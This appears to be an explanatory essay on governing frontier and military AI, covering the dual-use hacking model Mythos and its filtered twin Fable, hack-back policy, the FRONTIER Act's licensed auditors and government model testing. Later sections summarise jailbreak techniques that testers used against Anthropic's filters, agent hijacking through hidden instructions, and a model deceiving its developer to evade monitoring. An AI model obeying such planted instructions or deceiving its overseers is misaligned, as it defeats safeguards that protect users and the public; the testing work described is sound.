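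Military AI is a much wider category than autonomous weapons and includes software for payroll, translation and repairs. Payroll software raises ordinary questions of cost and reliability, and a government can buy it much as a company would. Military AI also includes decision-support tools, which may recommend a target to an officer who then decides whether to attack. The ICRC does not count these tools as autonomous weapons, but they still affect who dies, so the state needs to know how often their recommendations are wrong.

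A civilian model has a weapons-related capability if it could help someone make or use a weapon. The developer may sell such a model to the public without any military involvement. The arguments from responsibility, accountability and the state's position as buyer barely apply here. The proliferation argument applies directly, so frontier safety and weapons policy overlap. That argument concerns sale and release, which light-touch policy normally leaves to the developer.

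### Mythos as a product and a cyber weapon

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access only to its cyberdefence partners. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these were eleven organisations, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

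Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, explained that the skills that help defenders could also speed up attacks. It added that Anthropic's own safety policy had not required the restriction. Anthropic had discussed the model with US officials, and government organisations were among its outside testers. But no US law made it wait for their approval, so a private company decided who would receive a tool with obvious military uses.

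It is hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up by holding back Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available.

The overlap grew in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. The two models have the same weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), according to their *System Card* (2026). Fable has extra filters that detect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and pass them to an older, weaker model. On hacking tests, Fable therefore performs about as well as the older model, while Mythos does far better, so the same weights can serve as a consumer product or a potential cyber weapon depending on the filters.

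Preventing misuse then depends on the filters. Anthropic judged its safeguards against hacking extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. Within weeks the US government had imposed and lifted export controls on both models. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, by Gold for CNN, reports that the government acted after a partner, identified as Amazon, said it had found a way to get Mythos-level abilities out of Fable. Anthropic replied that other public models had similar weaknesses. If so, there is less reason to single out Anthropic, but the wider proliferation problem is worse.

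A model like Mythos Preview has far more civilian value than a missile. By Anthropic's account, it scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found what it estimated to be 6,202 flaws of high or critical severity. It also helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. A ban on the capability would also have denied defenders this help. The proliferation argument therefore supports controlling who gets access to such models much better than it supports banning their development.

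### Three hard cases

A company that traces a break-in to a server abroad may want to disable that server. The legal publication Lawfare distinguishes lawful defence of one's own network from "hack back", which usually means acting on somebody else's. The law firm Jenner & Block's summary of the Lawfare analysis, *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026), noted that no US federal framework authorised private offensive operations, which federal, state and foreign hacking laws broadly made criminal.

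The Trump administration has moved towards giving companies a larger role in cyber operations. Its March 2026 cyber strategy proposed incentives for companies to disrupt adversaries' networks. A White House official quoted by The Record denied that involving the private sector meant letting companies hack back at attackers or issuing letters of marque, the licences under which private ships once raided enemy vessels. An August memorandum then appeared to enlist companies against foreign hackers, according to Legal Insurrection's *Trump Cyber Strategy Taps Private Firms to Fight Foreign Hackers* (2026). Robert Graham, a security blogger quoted by The National (2026), read the memorandum more narrowly, as telling law-enforcement agencies to list actions they might allow companies to take.

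State responsibility is a better reason for caution about hack back than the monopoly argument. A government may be responsible for an attack if it empowers or directs a company to carry it out. The official commentary on the International Law Commission's rules, in an extract published by the African human rights group IHRDA, accepts that a private company can exercise governmental authority, and gives private prison guards as an example. The monopoly argument does not rule out hack back, because a state may permit private force, as states did with letters of marque. Weber also wrote about physical force, and it is debatable whether deleting files on a criminal's server counts.

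Hackers often work through computers they have hijacked, so a counterattack could disable a foreign hospital's server, and the United States could be held responsible. Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* reported similar warnings about collateral damage and disrupted investigations. In *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier called the proposal "an incredibly dumb idea", arguing that counterattack is a wartime tactic unsuited to peacetime. These objections are weaker against narrow operations that officials approve individually, but such operations are also much closer to ordinary government action.

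Suppose an American company publishes an open-weight model and a foreign army adapts it to plan raids. The foreign state is responsible for what its soldiers do. The United States would not become responsible merely because the company is American. Under the International Law Commission's rules, private conduct counts as a state's own if, for example, the state directs or controls it, or later adopts it. A state can also be responsible for helping another state break the law, but only if it knows the circumstances. An administration that helped sell the model to an army it knew to be committing abuses would have a much weaker case for denying responsibility.

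That leaves proliferation. Controlling sales does not prevent it here, because the army can download a copy without dealing with a seller. A government that wants to keep the model from the army has to prevent its publication, which keeps it from everyone else as well. This is worth doing only if the model would give the army something important that it could not easily get elsewhere. A model that is good at drafting reports would not, but one with Mythos's hacking skills might.

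Most suppliers of weapons-related capabilities never meant to arm anyone. Anthropic attributed Mythos's hacking ability to general skill at coding and reasoning, so a developer can create such a capability while trying to build a better programming assistant. Good intentions reduce the developer's blame but not the danger that the capability will spread. It makes sense to base duties on what tests find a model can do, which would spare most developers. If an army builds the same model into a targeting system, the state is responsible for the strikes whatever the supplier intended, though the supplier may want a right to refuse such work.

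### The nuclear comparison

Governments have controlled nuclear weapons more tightly than almost any other technology, so people who want strict control of AI often use nuclear controls as a model. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of all fissionable material, which is used in bombs and reactors, and of nearly all the plants that produced it. The act also restricted information about weapons, regardless of who had discovered it. A new act in 1954 let private companies run power reactors under licence but kept weapons under government control.

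Some of this could carry over to AI. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed that developers submit evidence of safety before large training runs, as builders of nuclear plants do. Regulators might later have to approve both the training and the release of the riskiest models. An international agency would monitor national rules, and only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips.

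Belfield based the comparison on hardware. Training a frontier model takes enormous, visible data centres and scarce chips, and many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies. He counted between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of dual-use equipment on the international nuclear control list. AI hardware may therefore be easier to control than nuclear equipment. He acknowledged that his proposals would be much less attractive if adding computing power stopped improving models, or if developers found ways to train them with far less computing power or across scattered sites.

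Once a model is trained, its weights are harder to control than plutonium because anyone who obtains them can copy them at almost no cost. Belfield reported in 2024 that no developer's security was likely to stop criminal gangs or insiders from stealing weights, let alone hostile states. Chip controls can limit how many people train such a model, but they are much less useful against people who steal or download one.

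Secrecy about software flaws can also harm the people who run the software. They need somebody to find and fix the flaws, whereas hardly anyone needs a bomb design to protect themselves. Anthropic therefore told the software's maintainers about flaws privately and withheld the details until they had a fix. Permanent secrecy, as with nuclear weapon designs, would have left the users exposed.

Public ownership is harder to apply to AI because the civilian and military goods are so similar. Ordinary reactor fuel needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, whereas only filters separate Fable from Mythos. A government that owned every model with dangerous capabilities would own some of the most useful software on the market. The nearest equivalent to public ownership in Belfield's work is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and companies would train frontier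 models together. He argued that this could be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to large technology firms.

Licensing transfers best to AI, since officials can decide whether to allow a release without owning the model. But they cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas they can shut down a reactor after licensing it. They therefore have to get the decision right the first time, which encourages them to delay.

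### The state as the likeliest misuser

Leaving weapons to the state is also risky, because the state may be the one most likely to misuse them. It has the largest arsenal and the most power to hide what it does. Weber observed that rulers need an obedient staff as well as the material means of force, and that they secure obedience with pay and honour. Because rulers depend on them, soldiers and officials have some power to refuse. In Petrograd in 1917, troops who would no longer fire on crowds helped bring down the tsar. Autonomous weapons could let a ruler use force with far fewer people who might refuse. Even safety testing adds to the risk of misuse by the state, because an agency that examines a model's hacking skills before release also learns how to use them.

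Defenders of constitutional control accept the danger but deny that the market is the remedy. If companies could sell weapons freely, the state would still be their richest customer, and private armies would be a new threat. A constitution can divide power over weapons among people who check one another. In the United States, Congress declares war and may not fund the army for more than two years at a time, courts can hear challenges, and voters can remove the president. A company that commanded its own weapons would have none of these internal checks.

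States can also bind themselves by treaty. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot predict. It points out that states banned blinding laser weapons before armies used them widely.

I find this reply convincing as a case against private armies, but much less reassuring about government use. Legislators and judges can check only what they know about, and secrecy and the speed of AI systems reduce what they can know in time. Many countries have no effective checks. Hack back is an early test of these checks in the United States, where the Constitution gives Congress the power to grant letters of marque. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill that would let the president issue them to cyber operators, and Bloomberg Government reported that Congress had taken no action on it. If the August 2026 memorandum has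 much the same effect as the bill would, companies will be attacking foreign networks with the president's permission but without a vote in Congress.

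## Technical standards and licensed auditors

Duties based on what a model can do work only if different testers reach similar conclusions about its capabilities. A technical standard is an agreed document that describes how to measure, build or manage something in enough detail that others can do it the same way.

In AI policy, "standard" can mean a measurement method, a performance threshold, a management process or a legal duty. For hacking ability, the measurement method might be to give a model 100 programs with known flaws and a fixed computing budget, then count how many it breaks into. The threshold might be 20 programs, above which the model counts as dangerous. In the management process, the company would run the test before each release, put a named person in charge of the decision and keep records. Under a legal duty, the company could face a penalty for not following that process.

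Most published AI standards describe management processes. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk, but it has no pass mark. A company could follow it, find that a model is dangerous, accept the risk and release it. Executive Order 14409 does provide for a threshold for hacking ability, but the threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot judge whether it is in the right place.

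### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

NIST normally publishes a draft, invites public comments, revises the text and issues it without a vote. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, approves a draft if at least two-thirds of the responsible committee's participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. ISO's process usually takes about three years, far longer than the gap between one frontier model and the next. Many of the experts who write the drafts work for companies that the standard will affect, because those companies have the knowledge and can pay for the experts' time.

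Technical standards are voluntary, but they can become binding. A customer can write a standard into a contract, and an insurer can refuse to cover a company that ignores it. A court can treat it as evidence of what reasonable care requires, though following common practice is not a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tug owners supplied radios. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

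Legislators can also refer to a standard in a statute. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, offered a defence to companies that found and corrected their own violations and followed either NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. California's SB 53 is less strict, requiring large developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards but letting them decide how closely to follow them.

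### Guidance from NIST and CAISI

In January 2025 NIST published a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which recommends that developers predict how criminals might misuse a model, test for dangerous abilities and match their safeguards to the risk. A year later NIST issued draft guidance on running automated benchmarks and reporting the results. In January 2026 CAISI asked the public how to secure AI agents, and in February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers agents' security, identity verification and protocols that let them work together. All of this is voluntary. It covers methods and processes, and does not set a level of danger at which every developer should withhold a model.

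One reason to go slowly is that a test can be badly wrong. In January 2025 CAISI's predecessor studied agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while attacks the testers developed for that model succeeded in 81%. A standard that tested only against the older attacks would have made a vulnerable product look fairly safe.

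Having no standard is also a problem, because each company chooses its own tests and customers cannot compare the results. A sensible compromise is to standardise the reporting first. Testers can state how many attempts they made, with what budget and against which safeguards, long before anyone agrees on a pass mark. Later testers can then see what earlier ones missed.

There is still no accepted way to turn a test score into a probability of serious harm, or to say how much a given safeguard reduces it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft that would have put CAISI into statute, shows how much work remains. It would have had CAISI catalogue the metrics that industry and academics use, test whether they work, and support guidelines on interpretability.

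### Who the audit bills cover

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the June draft. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the draft ran to 269 pages and would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it into separate bills. The frontier safety part, with many changes, became H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Both the draft and the Act address the lack of settled tests by licensing private organisations to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough.

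The June draft and the FRONTIER Act both apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The June draft had one main threshold, which required companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and hire a licensed auditor. The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, and each tier keeps the duties of the one before it.

| Developer | Size over the previous 36 months | Main duties added |
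|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Report on each new model at release; report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published safety framework; yearly outside audit; registration |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Assessment by a licensed verifier at least every six months |

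A company must meet both tests to enter a tier. A start-up that spent $12 billion but earned only $3 billion would therefore avoid review by the licensed verifier, however dangerous its model. The official in charge, a new Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department, could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. This is a weakness because better training methods are likely to give dangerous abilities to models below the threshold.

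Under the bill, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without filing a statement of its ownership and contacts and paying a fee. This registration is a little like licensing, but it still counts as light-touch under the definition used here because the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse a complete filing.

### How an audit would work

A large developer would first publish a framework describing the risk thresholds it has chosen, how it tests models against them, how it protects model weights from theft, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements. An outside auditor would check once a year whether the company had followed its own framework, and the company could be penalized if it had not.

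A developer could follow its own framework and still take inadequate precautions, so a very large developer would also need an independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether its precautions were adequate. In the June draft, a single licensed IVO both checked compliance with the framework and judged the precautions. To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods that the government found adequate. The developer would then have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems. METR had no right to such access when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, so it depended on the company's cooperation.

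Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would carry out any recommended corrections, and the IVO would have another seven days to give an opinion on whether the plan was sufficient. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy. This would give outsiders more information than the June draft, which provided only for government summaries of findings across audits.

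The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $200 billion and a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. Its expected harm is $100 billion, so on a simple comparison it passes. If an IVO put the chance at 3%, the expected harm would be $300 billion and the model would fail. No existing measurement method can tell 1% from 3%, and the benefits are hardly easier to forecast.

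An IVO's verdict would also have limited force. Developers that refuse access, skip reports or mislead the government would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The bill lists no penalty for failing the assessment, though later regulations could make some corrections compulsory. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model by emergency order. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes licensed verification, praised the bill but wanted the government to have ways to close gaps before a catastrophe was imminent.

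The June draft gave developers 15 days to report incidents and counted any failure of a model's risk controls, which could have included many minor faults. The FRONTIER Act gives them 72 hours after they have good reason to believe that a serious incident has occurred. Serious incidents include theft of model weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal might count as loss of control, a term the bill doesn't define. If so, OpenAI would have had to report it to the US Commerce Department, but not to the Australian government.

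### State laws and the fight over preemption

California, New York and Illinois acted before Congress did. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft closely followed the states' approach. The Illinois bill, SB 315, was then awaiting the governor's signature, and by September Saxena listed it among the state laws. The main differences are in deadlines, audits and fines.

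| Law or bill | Incident report when no life is in imminent danger | Outside audit | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Not required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Not required | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Required; auditors need no licence | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| June 2026 draft | 15 days | Licensed, twice a year | $1 million per violation per day |
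| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | Yearly, plus a licensed assessment every six months for the largest firms | $1 million per violation per day |

The June draft would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating how developers build AI models. Former congressman Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that this would turn the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling. The FRONTIER Act's ban is narrower, blocking new substantive obligations on developers only in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still pass laws on child safety and on how businesses use AI. But the ban has no expiry date, and Utah legislator Doug Fiefia had complained that even three years was "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

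The timing is also awkward because the bill's ban on state rules has no delayed start, while developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks and the licensed assessments would begin later still. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready. That change would be easy to make, and without it the country could spend a year or more with weaker rules than it has now.

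The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, shares Thierer's objection to conflicting state rules. It estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that about $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the group had assumed. The estimate concerns state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about three similar laws that cover a handful of very large developers.

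LegiScan's bill-tracking page *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists H.R. 9925 as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it on 23 July. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would keep stricter state laws in force and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Any bill that has not passed will lapse in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, so a reintroduced bill is more likely to resemble Trahan's outline than the July text.

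### Regulatory markets

The theory behind licensed verifiers comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argued that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to write good AI rules, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to voters. Under their proposal, the government would set the required outcomes and license private regulators, and AI companies would have to buy the services of one of them. Competition would give the regulators a reason to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcomes.

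Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, made a similar case for the FRONTIER Act, saying that perfect rules frozen in place won't work. Under the bill, each IVO proposes its own methods and can lose its licence if they become obsolete, so the bill doesn't fix specific tests in law. However, two IVOs may judge similar models by different methods, and a developer may prefer the more lenient IVO.

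The theory works best where the government can measure results. With self-driving cars, it could count crashes per million miles and drop the regulators whose clients crash most. Catastrophes are too rare to compare IVOs this way. If an IVO had five clients, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, there would be about a 60% chance that none of them caused one in a decade, so even a careless IVO could have a clean record. Officials would have to judge IVOs by their methods, which requires much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

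### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Under the bills, the developer chooses its IVO and pays for it. Credit-rating agencies had the same arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. The problem could be worse in frontier AI, where so few companies would fall into the top tier that an IVO might lose a third of its income if one client left.

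*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories then cut pollution. Rechecking would be less effective for AI because catastrophic risk is much harder to measure than smoke, but auditors chosen and paid by AI companies would have the same incentive to please their clients.

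The FRONTIER Act borrows some of these protections. In the yearly audits, neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. For IVOs, the Under Secretary would write the conflict-of-interest rules and could order a new assessment to check an earlier one. An IVO would lose its licence if its clients proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. However, injured people could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The sponsors may have feared that nobody would take on the work with unlimited liability, but this immunity means a negligent IVO would face almost no penalty except losing its licence. If the government assigned IVOs from the licensed list and paid them from a fee on developers, it would remove the clearest conflict of interest without needing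 more inspectors.

Government inspectors would not depend on the companies they inspect for business. But AI companies pay far more than the civil service for the skills inspectors would need, and a short-staffed inspectorate may have to rely on whatever a company chooses to show it. The June draft tried to address this with $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and the power to pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The FRONTIER Act as introduced authorises no comparable sum for the office that would license the IVOs. Private auditors can replace a large inspectorate, but the government still needs staff who can judge the quality of their audits.

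## Government testing of frontier models

Officials can learn to judge an audit by testing models themselves, as CAISI and UK AISI do. Neither institute can order a company to change or withhold a model, so their usefulness depends on finding problems the developer missed and persuading it to act.

### What a government tester can add

Some of the knowledge needed to test a model is secret. A company can hire hackers and biologists, but it cannot lawfully buy a classified weapon design. It therefore needs officials who have that knowledge to tell reliably whether a chatbot's answer about warheads is dangerous or nonsense.

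A government tester also earns nothing from the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose. Government testing is only a partial exception as long as developers can decline it.

Government testers can also give rival models the same tasks under the same conditions. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) published an assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. On the benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks) that DeepSeek reported, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On the benchmarks CAISI had committed to in advance, it was about eight months behind.

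| Benchmark | Subject | Are the tasks public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | Yes | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | Yes | 74% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | Yes | 32% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Partly | 46% | 79% |

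The two models are close on the public science and coding tests and far apart on the private ones. One likely reason is that public questions and answers end up in training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's model also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which are public.

CAISI combines such scores with a version of item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. Each model *i* has an ability *θᵢ* and each task *j* has a difficulty *δⱼ*. The chance that the model solves the task is *σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)*, where *σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)*. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times higher. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves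 half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time under this formula.

CAISI is independent of the companies but not of American commercial interests, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad. A finding that a Chinese model lags behind helps the department do that. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and published the scores, which made this result harder to dismiss as promotion.

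### A nuclear filter built on secret knowledge

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, has helped Anthropic build a classifier, a program that labels conversations about nuclear topics as worrying or harmless. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year in a secure environment trying to draw dangerous information out of its Claude models, then listed signs that distinguish talk about building a weapon from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see it, and Anthropic used it to build the classifier.

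Testing the classifier was difficult because the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used examples from the NNSA to generate artificial prompts, and the NNSA checked the labels. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and raised no false alarms.

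Real conversations were harder to classify. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that only discussed those events. A second tool, which looks at several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. But nobody can calculate its detection rate for real misuse, because the number of attempts it missed is unknown.

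This arrangement suits a light-touch policy well. The NNSA gained no power over Anthropic and did not have to reveal any weapon designs. Anthropic also planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could work with the NNSA in the same way if they chose.

### From access to fixes

CAISI tests frontier models under access agreements that cover them both before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, while Anthropic and OpenAI, which had signed in 2024, continued under updated terms. NIST says the agreements allow testing in classified settings, with evaluators from other agencies. The agreements have brought little openness, and Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*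 (2026) points out that the original ones did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

Developers often give government testers versions of a model with weaker safeguards or none. A model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, and a criminal who bypasses the refusal gains that ability. Testers therefore measure what a model can do separately from how well its safeguards work.

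A developer can put filters around a model and can also train the model itself to refuse requests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared another Chinese open-weight model with American ones. Testers measured the American models' abilities with the filters switched off but left the trained refusals in place on every model. The scores may therefore understate what someone could do with a downloaded open-weight model, because the refusals can be stripped out of any such model.

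ExploitBench, a test from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, measures how well a model can exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It can earn credit for up to 16 achievements, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code. Another test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and the model must complete a chain of 32 steps to finish the attack.

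These scores are hard to interpret as measures of danger without a human comparison. A human expert would take roughly 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. For biology and chemistry, the more useful measure is uplift, meaning how much more people can do with a model than without it. Testers might give one group of novices a model and another group only a search engine, then compare how far each gets with a laboratory plan. Official practice is still unsettled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a first draft, open for comment until February 2027. A month before the draft appeared, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described DualChem, a Scale AI test that should help agencies judge a model's chemistry risks.

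Before reporting a low score, testers have to make sure that it reflects the model and not a mistake in their own set-up. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checked its set-up by reproducing two results published by the developer, Z.ai. Leaving out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics tests lowered GLM-5.2's scores on them by 5–10%.

The developer then has to fix what the testers found. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives unusually detailed examples. Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the filters it uses against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. It also explained how the filters worked and showed the testers the filters' scores during attacks, so the testers could tell whether each new attempt was closer to succeeding.

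| What the government testers found | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| A false note that a human had reviewed the material could get it past the filter | Patched the flaw |
| A universal jailbreak hid harmful exchanges in an encoded form | Restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack |
| Ciphers and swapped characters disguised harmful requests | Improved detection of disguised content |
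| Harmful text passed when attackers split it into innocent-looking pieces | Made targeted changes to the filters |
| An automated system refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards in September 2025 |

The second row is the best evidence that government testing can change a product. Blocking only the one jailbreak would have left the product vulnerable to close variants. However, Anthropic chose these examples itself, so they are not evidence of how often developers leave a finding unfixed.

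### What the 2026 tests found

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Its published reports are narrower in scope. In those on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI assessed Chinese models and used American ones for comparison. It judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, but only a modest improvement on an older DeepSeek model.

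UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after its release, shortly before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights publicly. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

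On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two strongest models in earlier testing. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once it had been given a way in. They warned that the simulated network had no defenders and that its designers had deliberately included a route through it.

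Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. GLM-5.2 was less consistent. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack without an openly criminal motive. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

UK AISI's results on American models reach the public mainly through the developers. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This comparison favours UK AISI but may exaggerate the difference, because developers decide what goes into their reports and CAISI could have reported flaws privately or in a classified setting.

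### What a pass proves

If a model has a fixed chance *p* of failing each time someone tries a dangerous request, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on *p* of *1 − 0.05^(1/n)*, or roughly *3/n*.

If testers see no failures in 3,000 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%, because a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no failures. But a rate of 0.1% still means 1,000 failures in a million uses, and popular models handle far more than a million requests. Testers would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million.

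Many real tests are much smaller. Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on any of 41 flaws, but its success rate on similar flaws could still be as high as about 7%. It succeeded once in ten attempts on The Last Ones, which gives a 95% range for its success rate of about 0.3% to 45%. That overlaps with the range for a model that succeeds in seven of ten attempts, which is about 35% to 93%. The average number of steps is more informative here because it also uses the incomplete attempts.

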